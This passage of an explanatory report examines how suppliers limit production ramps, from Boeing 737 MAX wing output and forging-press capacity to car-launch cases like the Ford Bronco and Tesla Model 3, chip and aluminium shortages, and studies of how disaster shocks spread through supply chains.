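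The US accident investigators gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. They also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for not making Boeing fix repeated problems with removing parts. The FAA then capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. The cap therefore had several causes, since the regulator imposed it after the assembler made an error while repairing a supplier's work.

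The cap held back little production in 2024. Boeing delivered only 22 of its 737s a month that year, because it had slowed the line to bring quality under control and its machinists went on strike for more than seven weeks in the autumn. It had also stopped taking defective fuselages from Spirit and repairing them in Renton. The fuselages now waited in Wichita, which made Spirit's problems more visible. A higher cap could not have helped until Boeing got back to 38 a month, around May 2025.

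Boeing bought Spirit in December 2025, twenty years after selling the Wichita plant that became Spirit's main factory. Airbus took over the Spirit operations that made components for Airbus aircraft. The purchase's effect on 737 output is hard to measure because fuselage quality had begun to improve before the deal closed. Late parts from the former Spirit plants are now an internal problem for Boeing and Airbus.

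The FAA raised the cap to 42 a month in October 2025. It approved 47 the following May, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). The second increase is a rough test of whether the cap was limiting output. *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Boeing delivered 243 737s in the first half of 2026, or 40.5 a month, and 124 in the third quarter, or 41.3 a month. Deliveries hardly rose, so something else had become the limit, or had been very close to it all along.

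The test has weaknesses, because deliveries lag production, August and September are usually slow, and no factory reaches a new rate on the day it gets permission. But Boeing's chief executive, Ortberg, also told investors in September, "The area where we're constrained right now is our wings production," as Airways reported. Boeing builds all the MAX's wings in Renton, and work there had not sped up as planned. He added that the suppliers were in good shape for the next increase. Executives have good reason to blame suppliers when they can, so his statement is unusually good evidence that Boeing's own work was the limit.

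Ortberg did not say what was slowing the wing shop. Floor space is probably not the cause, because Renton was producing enough wings for 52 aircraft a month in 2018. After the long halt, the strike and the loss of experienced workers, workers there had to relearn how to build at that rate. Boeing may also be raising output slowly on purpose, since raising it too fast contributed to its earlier quality problems.

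The wing shop also limits how much a new assembly line can raise output. In July 2026 Boeing began loading 737s onto a new line in Everett. Millikan (2026), in *Boeing's Everett 737 MAX production line takes off July 6, CEO says*, describes the line as part of the plan to raise the monthly rate. It adds room for final assembly but makes no wings, so the two lines will share the same wing supply until Renton makes wings faster.

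In October Boeing said that it would need until 2027 to show it could sustain 47 a month, and that it would miss its goal of delivering 500 737s in 2026. To reach 500, it would have had to deliver 133 in the last quarter, only nine more than in the third. Boeing hopes to move to 52 a month in the second half of 2027. According to EconoTimes, that depends on FAA certification of the Everett line, steadier work in the wing shop and enough fuselages from Wichita, all of which Boeing or the regulator now controls. Boeing's long-term target is 63 a month, and it has studied rates of up to 70, according to *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026). Rates that high would strain suppliers that have not yet been tested because Boeing's own problems have limited production.

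### Castings and forgings

Many of those suppliers depend on a few foundries and forges. To make a casting, a foundry pours molten metal into a mould. For a turbine blade, workers make a wax copy, coat it with ceramic, melt out the wax and fill the shell with nickel alloy. They cool blades for the most demanding uses so slowly and evenly that each forms a single crystal, which keeps its shape better at high temperatures. Casting suits complicated shapes, including blades with cooling channels inside.

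To make a forging, a press squeezes hot but solid metal between shaped blocks called dies. This closes small gaps in the metal and makes its grain follow the shape of the part, which helps the part withstand repeated loads. Engine discs, landing gear legs and the fittings that join a wing to the body are typically forgings.

Few firms make the difficult castings and forgings. In the United States, the largest are Precision Castparts and Howmet Aerospace. A newcomer has to buy expensive equipment, scrap a lot of metal while it learns, and qualify each part with each customer before it earns anything. Customers have little reason to pay for a second source until the first is late. An existing foundry that wants to expand faces the same steps on a smaller scale, and can have more trouble replacing experienced workers who leave than replacing equipment.

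Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 narrowed the choice of suppliers further. Boeing stopped buying titanium from VSMPO-AVISMA, a Russian company with some of the world's largest presses. In 2023, Airbus, Safran and the investment firm Tikehau jointly bought Aubert & Duval, a French producer of forgings and special alloys.

The biggest presses take years to build. In 1950 the US Air Force began a programme that paid for ten large forging and extrusion presses, because private firms would not take the risk alone. The two largest, which can each exert 50,000 tons of force, started work in 1955 and are still in use. When Alcoa found cracks in one of them in 2008, the repair took about three years. Private firms do sometimes invest in presses of this size. Weber Metals, a German-owned forging company, opened a 60,000-ton press in California in 2018.

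These cases suggest that a new heavy press takes three to five years, and the first usable parts take longer. The forge has to make dies for each part, press trial pieces, cut some up to examine the metal and win the customer's approval. A press ordered at the start of 2027 might therefore make its first approved parts between 2030 and 2033. That is too late for Airbus's plan to build 75 jets a month or Boeing's plan to build 52.

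### Can the existing presses support the plans?

Aviation Week's *Forging Press Capacity Is Aerospace's Hidden Bottleneck*, an opinion article, argues that the industry has overlooked the limit set by forging presses. It compares output of about 101 single-aisle jets a month in 2018 with plans for more than 170. Another estimate, whose origin is unclear, is that existing presses can support at most about 130 a month, against plans for 163.

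Total planned output depends on which aircraft are included. Airbus plans to build 75 A320s a month and wants to build 13 A220s a month by 2028, while Boeing's long-term plan for the 737 is 63 a month, for a total of 151. Even if Boeing went to 70, the total would be only 158, so a figure of 163 or 170 probably also includes other aircraft, such as China's C919.

A ceiling of 130 aircraft a month could not have caused the recent shortfalls, because Airbus and Boeing delivered only about 96 single-aisle jets a month, including A220s, in the first nine months of 2026. But if the companies meet their nearer-term monthly targets of 75 A320s, 52 737s and 13 A220s, they will need forgings for 140 aircraft a month by about 2028. If they fall behind, as they usually do, and Airbus is making only 60 A320s a month by then, they will need forgings for 125.

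Yet forgings are already scarce for Pratt's parent company, which has had to divide them between new engines and repairs. If total press capacity is enough for 130 jets, the shortage must be in particular parts. An engine disc needs a fairly small press that keeps the metal and dies at the same high temperature, and a 50,000-ton press built for wing and body parts can't do that work. Long-haul jets, military orders and spare parts for older aircraft also use press time.

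The estimate could also be too low. Presses do not use a fixed number of hours per aircraft. If the presses behind the figure of 130 ran five days a week and could run six, they would support 156. The extra day would add nothing if they already run day and night, or if the furnaces and inspection rooms around them are full. Engineers can also machine some parts from thick plate instead of forging them, but this wastes more metal and requires new approval.

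Neither assembler's long-term plan assumes that output will be capped at 130. Ortberg's confidence in his suppliers is some evidence against such a cap, but he was talking about the next increase, to 52 a month, and the two companies' long-term plans would test suppliers much harder. Forges make their parts many months before an aircraft is finished, so if the estimate is right, lead times for large forgings should lengthen well before output reaches 130.

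A forge owner deciding whether to buy a press also has to consider demand after the current production increase. The press may last sixty years, but Airbus wants to replace the A320 in the second half of the 2030s and is already testing ways to make composite wings at a high rate. Composite wings would probably need fewer aluminium forgings and more titanium ones. A new press that begins approved work in 2031 may make A320 parts for only five or ten years before its owner has to qualify it for a different aircraft.

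## Car launches and shortages held up by one part

In 2022 Ford built more Broncos every two days than Airbus delivered A320-family jets in all of 2025. At that rate a carmaker can find and fix a fault in weeks, while an aircraft maker may need a year, so a slow supplier should matter less in car production.

News about parts shortages at carmakers mixes two situations. In a launch, a supplier tries to make a new part at a rate it has never reached. In a shock, a supplier that has made a part for years suddenly stops delivering enough of it because of a fire, an export ban or competition from a richer customer. Only a launch tests ramp coupling directly. A shock shows how much a carmaker depends on one part, and is relevant to ramps mainly when ending it requires new capacity.

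### The Ford Bronco's roof

The Bronco is an off-road vehicle with a removable roof, which Ford revived after 25 years. When shipments began in June 2021, Ford had spent $750 million upgrading its Michigan Assembly Plant and had more than 125,000 orders, according to Ford (2021). Buyers could choose a fabric soft top or a plastic hardtop, and Ford expected 80% of Broncos to have the hardtop. The German company Webasto made the hardtops in a new $47.9 million plant in Plymouth, Michigan, according to Payne's *Bronco bug*.

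Webasto's roof plant held up Ford's more expensive assembly plant. Ford had already moved the Bronco's launch from spring to summer because Webasto could not get production running while the pandemic restricted travel, according to Bloomberg's *Ford Bronco SUV Roof Problem Sparks More Production Delays* (2021). Much of Webasto's tooling and testing equipment was in northern Italy and Wuhan, where Covid hit early and hard, and the company could not hire enough workers in Michigan. Ford Authority's *2021 Ford Bronco Hardtop Supplier Is Struggling Mightily To Meet Demand* (2021) reports that Ford put in millions of dollars and sent many of its own employees to help.

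Ford also postponed the painted hardtop so that Webasto could concentrate on a single unpainted version, and it offered buyers a place in the September schedule if they switched to a soft top. By July only about 60% of the Broncos it built had hardtops. Reducing this share let Ford build more Broncos with the same supply of hardtops. For example, 60 hardtops are enough for 75 Broncos if 80% of them need one, and for 100 if only 60% do. Ford could promise an earlier car to anyone who gave up the hardtop, which suggests that the supply of hardtops was limiting production.

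In August Ford found that the roofs it did have were faulty. Exposed or unsealed edges let in moisture, and a honeycomb pattern showed through the surface. Ford decided to replace every hardtop it had fitted so far, and held thousands of finished Broncos in parking lots near the factory. Like Airbus's gliders, these vehicles were waiting for one part, although they already had a faulty version of it. By then Ford had delivered only 4,078 Broncos, according to Reuters (White, 2021).

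Ford's *Customer Satisfaction Program 21B49* (2022), a bulletin to dealers, allows only about an hour's labour to swap a roof, plus about half an hour to fit new side glass. The delay came from waiting for good roofs. Ford sent the first ones to Broncos it had already built, and moved many unbuilt orders to the 2022 model year. It kept Webasto as its supplier, and Webasto agreed to open another Michigan plant. By December, according to The Truth About Cars' *Ford Blows Their Top, Disposing of Defective Bronco Lids* (2021), Ford had fitted new roofs to all the Broncos it was holding.

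Output recovered at about the same time, according to Ford's monthly figures posted on an owners' forum. *Bronco September 2021 Sales & Production Highlights* lists 3,916 Broncos, and *Bronco December 2021 Sales & Production Highlights* lists 10,851. The 2022 total of 139,062 in *Bronco December 2022 and Full-Year 2022 Sales & Production Numbers* averages about 11,600 a month. The launch slipped by a season, and Ford then needed about four months from announcing the defect to approach a normal rate.

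Besides the roof problems, White mentions a chip shortage, though Ford Authority reported in July that chips had affected the Bronco less than most models. Jeff Marentic, a Ford general manager, told The Drive in *Every 2021 Ford Bronco With a Hardtop Needs a New One* that the company's hardtops were falling short in both volume and quality. The Bronco is a clear case of a supplier limiting a launch.

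Roof quality took longer to stabilize than production volume. In 2021 Ford had called the earlier honeycomb problem purely cosmetic. In May 2026 it recalled 16,200 Broncos from the 2021 and 2022 model years, an estimated 5% of them defective, because the outer skin of the roof could crack and come off on the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V299* (2026), which Ford filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the fault to process and equipment settings that Webasto did not get right until September and December 2021. Some of the recalled Broncos were built as late as January 2022, well after Ford had started fitting replacement roofs.

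### Tesla's Model 3 and the line that built its batteries

Tesla began building the Model 3, its first car for the mass market, in July 2017. The output figures fell far short of the plan:

| Period | Plan | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | 1,500 cars | 260 cars |
| End of December 2017 | 5,000 a week | Under 1,000 a week |
| End of March 2018 | 5,000 a week, later cut to 2,500 | About 2,000 a week |
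| End of June 2018 | 5,000 a week (third date) | About 5,000 a week |

The plan of 1,500 cars comes from the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hitch in Nevada gigafactory slows Tesla Model 3 production*. DW's *Tesla posts record quarterly loss* (2017) reported that Tesla had first postponed its target of 5,000 cars a week from December to late in the next quarter. Tesla reached the target about six months late and did not hold that rate at first. Tesla (2018) told shareholders that it averaged roughly 4,300 cars a week from July to September 2018.

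The main constraint on Model 3 production in 2017 was at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, where machines pack cells into modules. On the *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), chief executive Elon Musk said that only two of the module line's four zones were in good shape. In zone two, a subcontractor hired to make the machines work together had "really dropped the ball", and Tesla had been slow to realise how badly. Tesla took over the work and redesigned it. Musk said the company had redone 20 to 30 man-years of software in four weeks, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Model 3 delays due to battery module assembly line* and Fortune (2017).

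Unlike Webasto, which was late with a part, this subcontractor was late with a production line that Tesla would then run itself. Tesla could not have covered the delay with a stock of finished parts, and a second supplier would have had to start the engineering again. Companies that build or equip factories rarely appear in lists of a product's suppliers, but while production is ramping up they can matter as much as the firms that make the parts.

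The subcontractor explains only some of the delay, since Musk blamed it for just one of the two troubled zones. Tesla gave a broader reason in its letter to shareholders, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shares Details of Model 3 Production Woes in Q3 Earnings Update* (2017). The company said the car was easy to build, but the line was far more automated than almost any other, and starting up that much automation was hard. Events in 2018 support this explanation. Tesla tore out a complicated conveyor system at its car factory in Fremont, California, put people back on some jobs, and added another assembly line in a large tent, which helped it reach 5,000 cars a week for the first time. By then, Musk had called the excessive automation his own mistake.

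The constraint moved from a subcontractor's work to Tesla's own module line and then to final assembly. If the subcontractor had delivered on time, Tesla would probably have run into its other problems sooner and still missed its December target.

### Launches at Volvo

Both of those launches became famous because they went wrong. Volvo let researchers follow several of its launches in the 1990s, which provide a less dramatic sample. When it introduced the S80 saloon in 1998, the supply of materials was one of four sources of disturbance that slowed the start, along with machinery and equipment, personnel, and product design. The categories alone don't show how much production Volvo lost to each.

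Almgren's dissertation, *Pilot Production and Manufacturing Start-up in the Automotive Industry* (1999), draws on six case studies at Volvo, covering engine production in Skövde and car assembly in Torslanda and Gent. It treats trial production and the ramp-up that follows as one process, and measures how long the plant takes to meet its quality and volume targets and how much disturbances along the way add to the cost. A related case study, *Start-up of advanced manufacturing systems* (Almgren, 1999), examined "full-speed testing", in which a line is run at full speed to find its limits and those of its staff. The study found tentative evidence that the supply of materials, the way work was organised and the plant's capacity to solve problems were each linked to how quickly performance improved.

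The Volvo S70, a revision of the Volvo 850 with 1,800 engineering changes, is an example of a good ramp. Volvo planned to reach full output in four weeks, and Juerging and Milling, in *Manufacturing start-ups in the automobile industry*, report from Almgren's data that daily output stayed close to plan for most of that time. Volvo also wanted 90% of cars to leave the line without a noted fault 30 days after the start, but reaching that target took about 80 days. Output figures alone would not have shown this delay. The S70 had an easier start than the Bronco because it replaced a similar car on an existing line. Juerging and Milling put a normal ramp at three to twelve months.

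They also built a simulation to explain how faults spread. Only experienced workers can repair every kind of fault, so a rise in faulty cars pulls those workers off the line. The remaining workers are slower and make more mistakes, which creates more cars to repair. In the simulation, a plant built cars faster if it saved its engineering changes until after the ramp than if it made each one as soon as someone found the need for it. Waiting also gives suppliers time to solve their own problems before the design changes again. However, the result depends on assumed values, and some changes can't wait, such as the fix for Ford's faulty roofs.

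Broader figures on launches come mostly from firms with services to sell. The consultancy PwC forecast 20 to 40 delayed car launches a year through 2026, and said the usual causes were poor planning for risks and late detection of problems. An executive at the delivery company DHL, quoted in Automotive Logistics' *Getting launches off to a flying start*, attributed 30% of launch delays to logistics. Neither figure separates delays where a supplier could not make enough parts from delays where the parts were in the wrong place.

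### The chip shortage of 2021

The chip shortage disrupted the production of cars that were already being made. When car factories closed in the spring of 2020, carmakers cut their orders for parts, and their suppliers cut their orders for chips. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to makers of computers, phones and games consoles, whose sales were booming. Car sales recovered within months, much faster than carmakers had expected. When they ordered chips again, they had to wait behind other customers.

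Carmakers had little power to get chip-making capacity back. Car chips brought in only about 3% of revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the largest maker of chips for other firms. Most carmakers bought electronic units from tier 1 suppliers such as Bosch. Those suppliers bought chips from firms such as NXP and Renesas, which had TSMC make some of them. A carmaker's change of plan had to pass through each of these firms, and a chip then took three months or more to make.

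Chipmakers could not add capacity quickly, because a new plant takes two to three years or more to build. Many car chips also use older production methods, and few companies wanted to invest in them. A plant for cheap controllers might open just as the shortage ended, and chipmakers had to guess how many of the new orders were real. In 2021, a winter storm in Texas, a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan and Covid closures in Malaysia reduced supply further.

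Industry forecasters estimated that the chip shortage cut world output by roughly 8 million to 10 million vehicles in 2021, around a tenth of the normal total, and by about 3 million more in 2022. The shortage was largely over by the middle of 2023. These figures are estimates because they compare actual output with what forecasters thought carmakers would otherwise have built. Counts of parked, unfinished vehicles give firmer evidence for some firms. In mid-2022, General Motors had about 95,000 vehicles with missing parts, mostly chips.

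The chip shortage hurt some carmakers more than others. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had required suppliers to hold several months' stock of chips. That stock kept production going through the first half of 2021, but in August Toyota had to cut its production plan for September by 40%. Tesla rewrote software so that its cars could use chips that were easier to find, and its deliveries rose by 87% in 2021. Other carmakers sold cars without heated seats or touchscreens. Whether a missing chip stopped production therefore depended on whether engineers could design around it or customers would accept the car without the feature.

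### A fire and an export ban

On 16 September 2025 a fire at Novelis's aluminium plant in Oswego, New York, damaged the hot mill, which rolls thick slabs of metal into thinner strip. The plant supplied about 40% of the aluminium sheet that US carmakers used. Ford depended on it most, because its F-150 pickup, one of the best-selling vehicles in the country, has an aluminium body.

Ford expected to lose 90,000 to 100,000 vehicles in the last quarter of 2025, and $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profit. It stopped building the electric F-150 so that it could use the metal it had for more profitable petrol and hybrid trucks. Novelis imported sheet from its plants abroad, and the US tariff on that sheet was 50%. Ford also planned to add workers and build about 50,000 extra trucks in 2026, which would recover roughly half of the loss.

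Novelis first hoped to restart the mill early in 2026, then moved the date up to December 2025. A second fire broke out in November. By February 2026, Ford did not expect the mill to be fully running until sometime between May and September, eight months to a year after the first fire. The repair took so long because a hot mill is one very large machine. Other mills in North America had little spare capacity to take on its work.

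The Nexperia shortage began with a government decision, not an equipment failure. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes diodes and transistors that cost a few cents and go into almost every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company, citing worries about its management and the loss of technology. Days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of the chips it made in Europe.

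Honda stopped a plant in Mexico in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. It estimated its loss at about 110,000 vehicles. China began to allow some exports in November, after talks with the United States, and the Mexican plant restarted that month. But the supplier's European and Chinese halves were still in dispute, and Honda had to stop production again around the New Year, this time in Japan and China. Other firms make similar parts, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it, so in the first few weeks existing stocks mattered more than other suppliers.

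### Memory chips in 2026

In 2026, carmakers again lost chip supply to other buyers, this time AI data centres. Huang (2026), in *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed*, reported that chipmakers were diverting memory capacity to data centres and that cars with advanced software were among the products hit hardest, especially in China. In June, US trade groups for the car, retail, electronics and medical device industries wrote jointly to the government about the shortage, according to TechNews' *搶不到記憶體 美汽車、消費電子產業籲政府解決* (2026).

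So far the clearest effect has been on costs. Morales (2026) reports in *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* that GM warned of large increases and the Chinese carmaker BYD raised the price of its driver-assistance systems by 20%. In November a Bosch executive in China said that higher memory prices had added about €2 billion to the group's costs worldwide, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026).

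A shortage can raise prices without stopping many factories because memory is a small part of what a car costs. Suppose a car sells for $40,000 and needs $100 of memory. If the price of memory triples, the carmaker would still rather pay the extra $200 than lose the sale. Paying more works only while someone has chips to sell that the carmaker's systems can use. Huang (2026) reported in *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains* that carmakers were already taking steps to protect their supplies in July, which suggests that they did not expect money alone to be enough.

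### How cars compare with aircraft

| Case | What ran short | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Bronco launch, 2021 | Roofs | About four months after Ford announced the defect |
| Model 3 launch, 2017–18 | Working production lines | About six months beyond the planned date |
| Chips, from late 2020 | Capacity for older kinds of chip | About two and a half years |
| Novelis, from September 2025 | Aluminium sheet | Eight months to a year, as expected in February 2026 |
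| Nexperia, from October 2025 | Diodes and transistors | Weeks at most plants, with some stoppages into January |
| A320 engines, from 2023 | Sound discs, repairs and new engines | More than three years, and still limiting output |

The two car launches got past their delays much faster than the 787 did, partly because cars are built in high volume. On a line that makes hundreds of cars a day, faults appear quickly and workers get constant practice. *Start of Production in Low-Volume Manufacturing Industries* found that a lack of chances to test and refine the product was a main source of trouble when low-volume industries start production. In the summer of 2007, Boeing had only one 787 to learn from.

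Approval is also simpler for cars than for aircraft. In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own models as meeting the safety rules, and no regulator has to approve a roof before the company sells it. Webasto changed its process in September 2021 and again in December, and Ford could use the new roofs as soon as it was satisfied with them. An aircraft supplier that changed a critical process twice in four months might have to requalify its parts each time. The 2026 recall suggests that the car industry's speed has drawbacks, although stricter approval might not have caught a skin that took years to peel.

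Many car parts that fit only one model have a single supplier, as in aircraft, so second sources made less difference than one might expect. Ford had no other maker of Bronco hardtops, but some customers would accept a soft top instead, whereas an airline can't accept an A320 with one engine.

Carmakers lose most of these advantages when ending a shortage requires a new plant. The chip shortage lasted longer than most delays in car launches because chip plants take a long time to expand, whoever their customers are. Nexperia's customers recovered soonest because the factories already existed and two governments only had to let them ship.

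### What reaches the news

Most of these cases are known because they went badly, so they can't show how common supplier limits are. Newspapers have little to report about a launch like the S70's, where output was close to plan from the first weeks. The press also prefers shortages with one simple cause that readers can picture. Photographs of Broncos with "Bad Roof" scribbled on them spread from an owners' forum to The Drive, but a slow station inside a factory doesn't produce pictures like that.

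Headlines can also go beyond the facts. Carscoops published *AI Is Eating All The Chips Your Next Car Needs* in July 2026, but four months later car executives in China were still talking mainly about their profit margins. Finding out how often suppliers limit output requires surveying firms chosen regardless of whether anything went wrong.

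## How often suppliers limit output: surveys and natural experiments

In two large official surveys, factories report every quarter what is limiting their output. Their answers give a rough idea of how often managers blame a shortage of materials. Natural experiments, in which an outside event such as an earthquake cuts off supplies to some firms but not others, are better for measuring how much output firms lose when a supplier can't deliver.

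### What plant managers report

The European Commission asks manufacturers, "What main factors are currently limiting your production?" They can answer that nothing is, or choose from insufficient demand, a shortage of labour, a shortage of material or equipment, financial constraints and other factors. In the US Census Bureau's Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization, managers estimate what their plant could make with its present machinery if it had all the labour and materials it needed. If the plant is making less than that, they give the reasons. Managers can name several factors in both surveys, but usually only one is the binding constraint, so the share of managers who name materials probably overstates how often materials limit output.

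Before 2020, usually fewer than one in ten EU manufacturers said a shortage of materials or equipment limited their output. Early in 2022, during the chip shortage and the wider disruption after the pandemic, about half did. In the United States, the share of plants citing materials rose from roughly one in ten to nearly four in ten by the end of 2021. The share citing labour also rose, to more than a quarter of manufacturers in the EU and about four in ten plants in the United States. In ordinary years, manufacturers in both places most often cite a lack of orders.

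Shortages have since become much less common. In October 2025, 5.5% of German manufacturers reported supply problems to the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, according to the Reuters reporter Chambers. The share was more than 80% at the end of 2021. That October, 36.9% of German companies were short of orders, according to Eunews' *One in three companies in Germany is struggling with a shortage* (2025). Investing.com's *German manufacturers face rising supply bottlenecks for electronics* (2025) reported that supply problems affected 10.4% of electronics makers, up from 3.8% in April, and that ifo attributed the problems to restrictions on trade in rare earths.

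American factories used 75.7% of their capacity in the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 78.2% since 1972, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). Machines can sit idle because demand is weak or because a plant is waiting for parts. This figure also depends on managers' estimates of what their plants could make, because the Federal Reserve (2026) uses the Census Bureau's survey to estimate capacity.

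Suppliers limit output at a small minority of factories in most years and at perhaps half in a very bad one. The bad years may be the better guide for an assembler planning a ramp. In an ordinary year, most factories have too few orders and their suppliers have spare capacity. An assembler trying to go from 50 aircraft a month to 75 has more orders than it can fill, as many firms did in 2021. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic was also closing factories and ports that year.

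How often suppliers appear to limit output depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. BCCCI's *80% of EU enterprises report global value chain constraints* describes a survey in which 80% of EU firms said that, between 2021 and 2023, their international supply chains had met at least one constraint or they had reorganised them. The most common problem, named by 62%, was the cost of energy, which reduces a factory's profits but doesn't necessarily slow its production.

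The surveys can also miss shortages. Suppose a seat maker has seats ready, but the aircraft factory stops taking them because it has no engines. The seat maker will report insufficient demand, though the cause is a shortage at another supplier. The Commission's category of "material and/or equipment" combines short delays with long ones, because a plant short of steel and a plant waiting for a new furnace give the same answer.

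### Suppliers hit by disasters in the United States

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied what happens to a company when a natural disaster strikes one of its suppliers. They used 41 hurricanes, blizzards, floods and other disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion of damage. American listed companies have to name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales, so the researchers could link suppliers with 2,051 customers.

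They compared the sales growth of customers whose supplier had its headquarters in a county hit by disaster with that of companies whose suppliers were not hit. They left out supplier-customer pairs within 300 miles of each other, since the same storm might have hit both. An affected supplier's sales growth fell by 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points over the next three quarters. Its customers' growth fell by 2 to 3 points, a large effect given that the supplier accounted for only about 2.5% of a customer's costs on average.

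The customers' losses depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat had no direct measure of this, so they tried three indirect ones:

| Sign that a supplier is hard to replace | Fall in customers' sales growth when such a supplier was hit | Fall when another supplier was hit |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry makes mostly specialised goods | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| It spends heavily on research | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
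| It holds many recent patents | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

The first two figures in the last column are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the third barely is. When a supplier was hard to replace, its customers lost about as much, in percentage terms, as the suppliers that were hit typically did. The minimum rule, under which the scarcest input sets output, predicts roughly this. When the supplier made something ordinary, customers apparently bought it elsewhere or drew on their stocks.

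The effect on customers was clearest from the third to the fifth quarter after the disaster and had disappeared by about the seventh. Sales did not rebound afterwards to make up the loss, so the customers seem to have lost those sales for good. Other suppliers to the same customers also lost sales, but only when the stricken supplier was hard to replace. Like the seat maker, which does not itself wait for engines, these suppliers would probably have blamed weak demand in a survey.

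Barrot and Sauvagnat also found no effect when the customer's relationship with the stricken supplier was inactive. This makes it unlikely that customers suffered simply because their own buyers lived near the disaster, since that would have hurt them whether or not they were still doing business with the supplier. The headquarters address is a crude guide to where a company makes things, as the average supplier had only 60% of its employees there, and this error probably makes the estimates too small. The results also cover only fairly large listed companies, and they give the size of the damage rather than its frequency. In any one quarter, only 1.4% of the customers had a supplier hit by a disaster.

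### Japanese-owned plants in America after the 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and disabled the Fukushima nuclear power plant. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month. Japanese companies' plants in the United States were undamaged, but many of their parts came from Japan.

In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) used these plants to estimate how easily firms can replace one input with another. According to their 2015 working paper, inputs from Japan made up nearly 22% of the costs of Japanese-owned firms in the United States, compared with 1% for other firms. The working paper compares the Japanese-owned firms from January 2009 to December 2011 with other multinationals, weighted to resemble them in size and industry.

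Imports of parts by the Japanese-owned firms fell far below trend, reached their lowest point in June and recovered only in October. Output fell by about the same percentage, with no lag, and was 53% below its earlier level at its lowest point in May. This is consistent with production that needs parts in fixed proportions, where losing half the parts halves output, and it suggests that the firms had little useful stock.

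Monthly output figures did not exist for most of these firms, so the researchers used their exports to Canada and Mexico instead. Exports might be a poor substitute if firms short of parts served their American customers first, so the researchers also looked at car plants, where monthly production data were available. Output at the North American plants of Toyota, Honda and three other Japanese carmakers fell to nearly 60% below trend in May and was close to normal by September, which agrees well with the export data.

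The firms kept most of their workers, which suggests that output fell in step with imports because the workers had nothing to assemble. A firm that could freely adjust everything else might instead have cut its staff and other purchases to match the missing parts, and its output would then have fallen by the same percentage even if it was good at replacing inputs. It is harder to rule out that Japanese-owned firms suffered in some other way through their parent companies, because very few of them used only a small amount of Japanese parts.

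From the wider data, Boehm and his co-authors estimated that the Japanese-owned firms had an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and labour and machinery. An elasticity of zero would mean fixed proportions. They suggest that the elasticities are so low because these firms buy specialised parts from within the same company. That can't be the only reason, because American firms with no operations abroad bought almost nothing this way and still had a fairly low elasticity of 0.42 between materials.

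### How the losses spread within Japan

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects of the same earthquake through supply chains within Japan. They used a credit-reporting agency's records of who bought from whom, which covered about half of all Japanese firms. Their sample was 750,237 firms with sales figures for three years. About 21,000 firms were in the 41 towns and cities the government had declared a disaster area.

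For every other firm, they counted how many supplier or customer links separated it from the disaster area. They then compared sales growth in the following year with that of firms at least five links away, leaving out the four worst-hit prefectures entirely:

| Position in the supply chain | Shortfall in sales growth |
|---|---|
| Customers of firms in the disaster area | 3.8 points |
| Customers of those customers | 2.8 points |
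| Four links down the chain | 2.1 points |
| Suppliers of firms in the disaster area | 3.1 points |
| Suppliers of those suppliers | 2.1 points |
| Four links up the chain | 1.0 point |

The customers' losses fit a shortage of parts, while the suppliers had mostly lost a buyer. These groups did not differ significantly before the earthquake. The pattern also appeared in western Japan, which has a separate electricity grid and had no power shortage. Among firms with a single plant, the loss for direct customers was smaller, at 2.3 points, perhaps because some of the larger firms had their own plants in the disaster area.

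Firms inside the disaster area seem to have done better than their customers, with a shortfall of only 3.3 points. But the researchers compared those firms with the rest of the country, which included customers and suppliers that the earthquake had hurt indirectly. The shortfall would probably have been larger in a comparison with distant firms alone.

Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the earthquake reduced Japan's economic growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points. In their model, the reduction would have been 0.21 points without links between firms inside and outside the disaster area, so supply chains more than doubled the damage. National industrial production was down 13.4% in April 2011, and its growth returned to the earlier rate within a year of the earthquake.

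Although the losses spread, the researchers estimate a fairly high elasticity of substitution of 1.18 between inputs from different suppliers. These findings are compatible because a firm can lose sales when its customers can switch to other sellers. If a pump maker can't get castings and has to raise its prices, its customers buy other pumps. Another pump maker's sales then rise, so the country loses less than the first firm does. Part of the 3.8-point shortfall may therefore be business that moved from one Japanese firm to another.

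### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 natural gas provided about 27% of Germany's energy, and 55% of that gas came from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people in German industry thought the economy could not survive without Russian gas. "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" asked Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF. In March, a group of economists forecast that losing that gas would reduce gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.5% to 3%.

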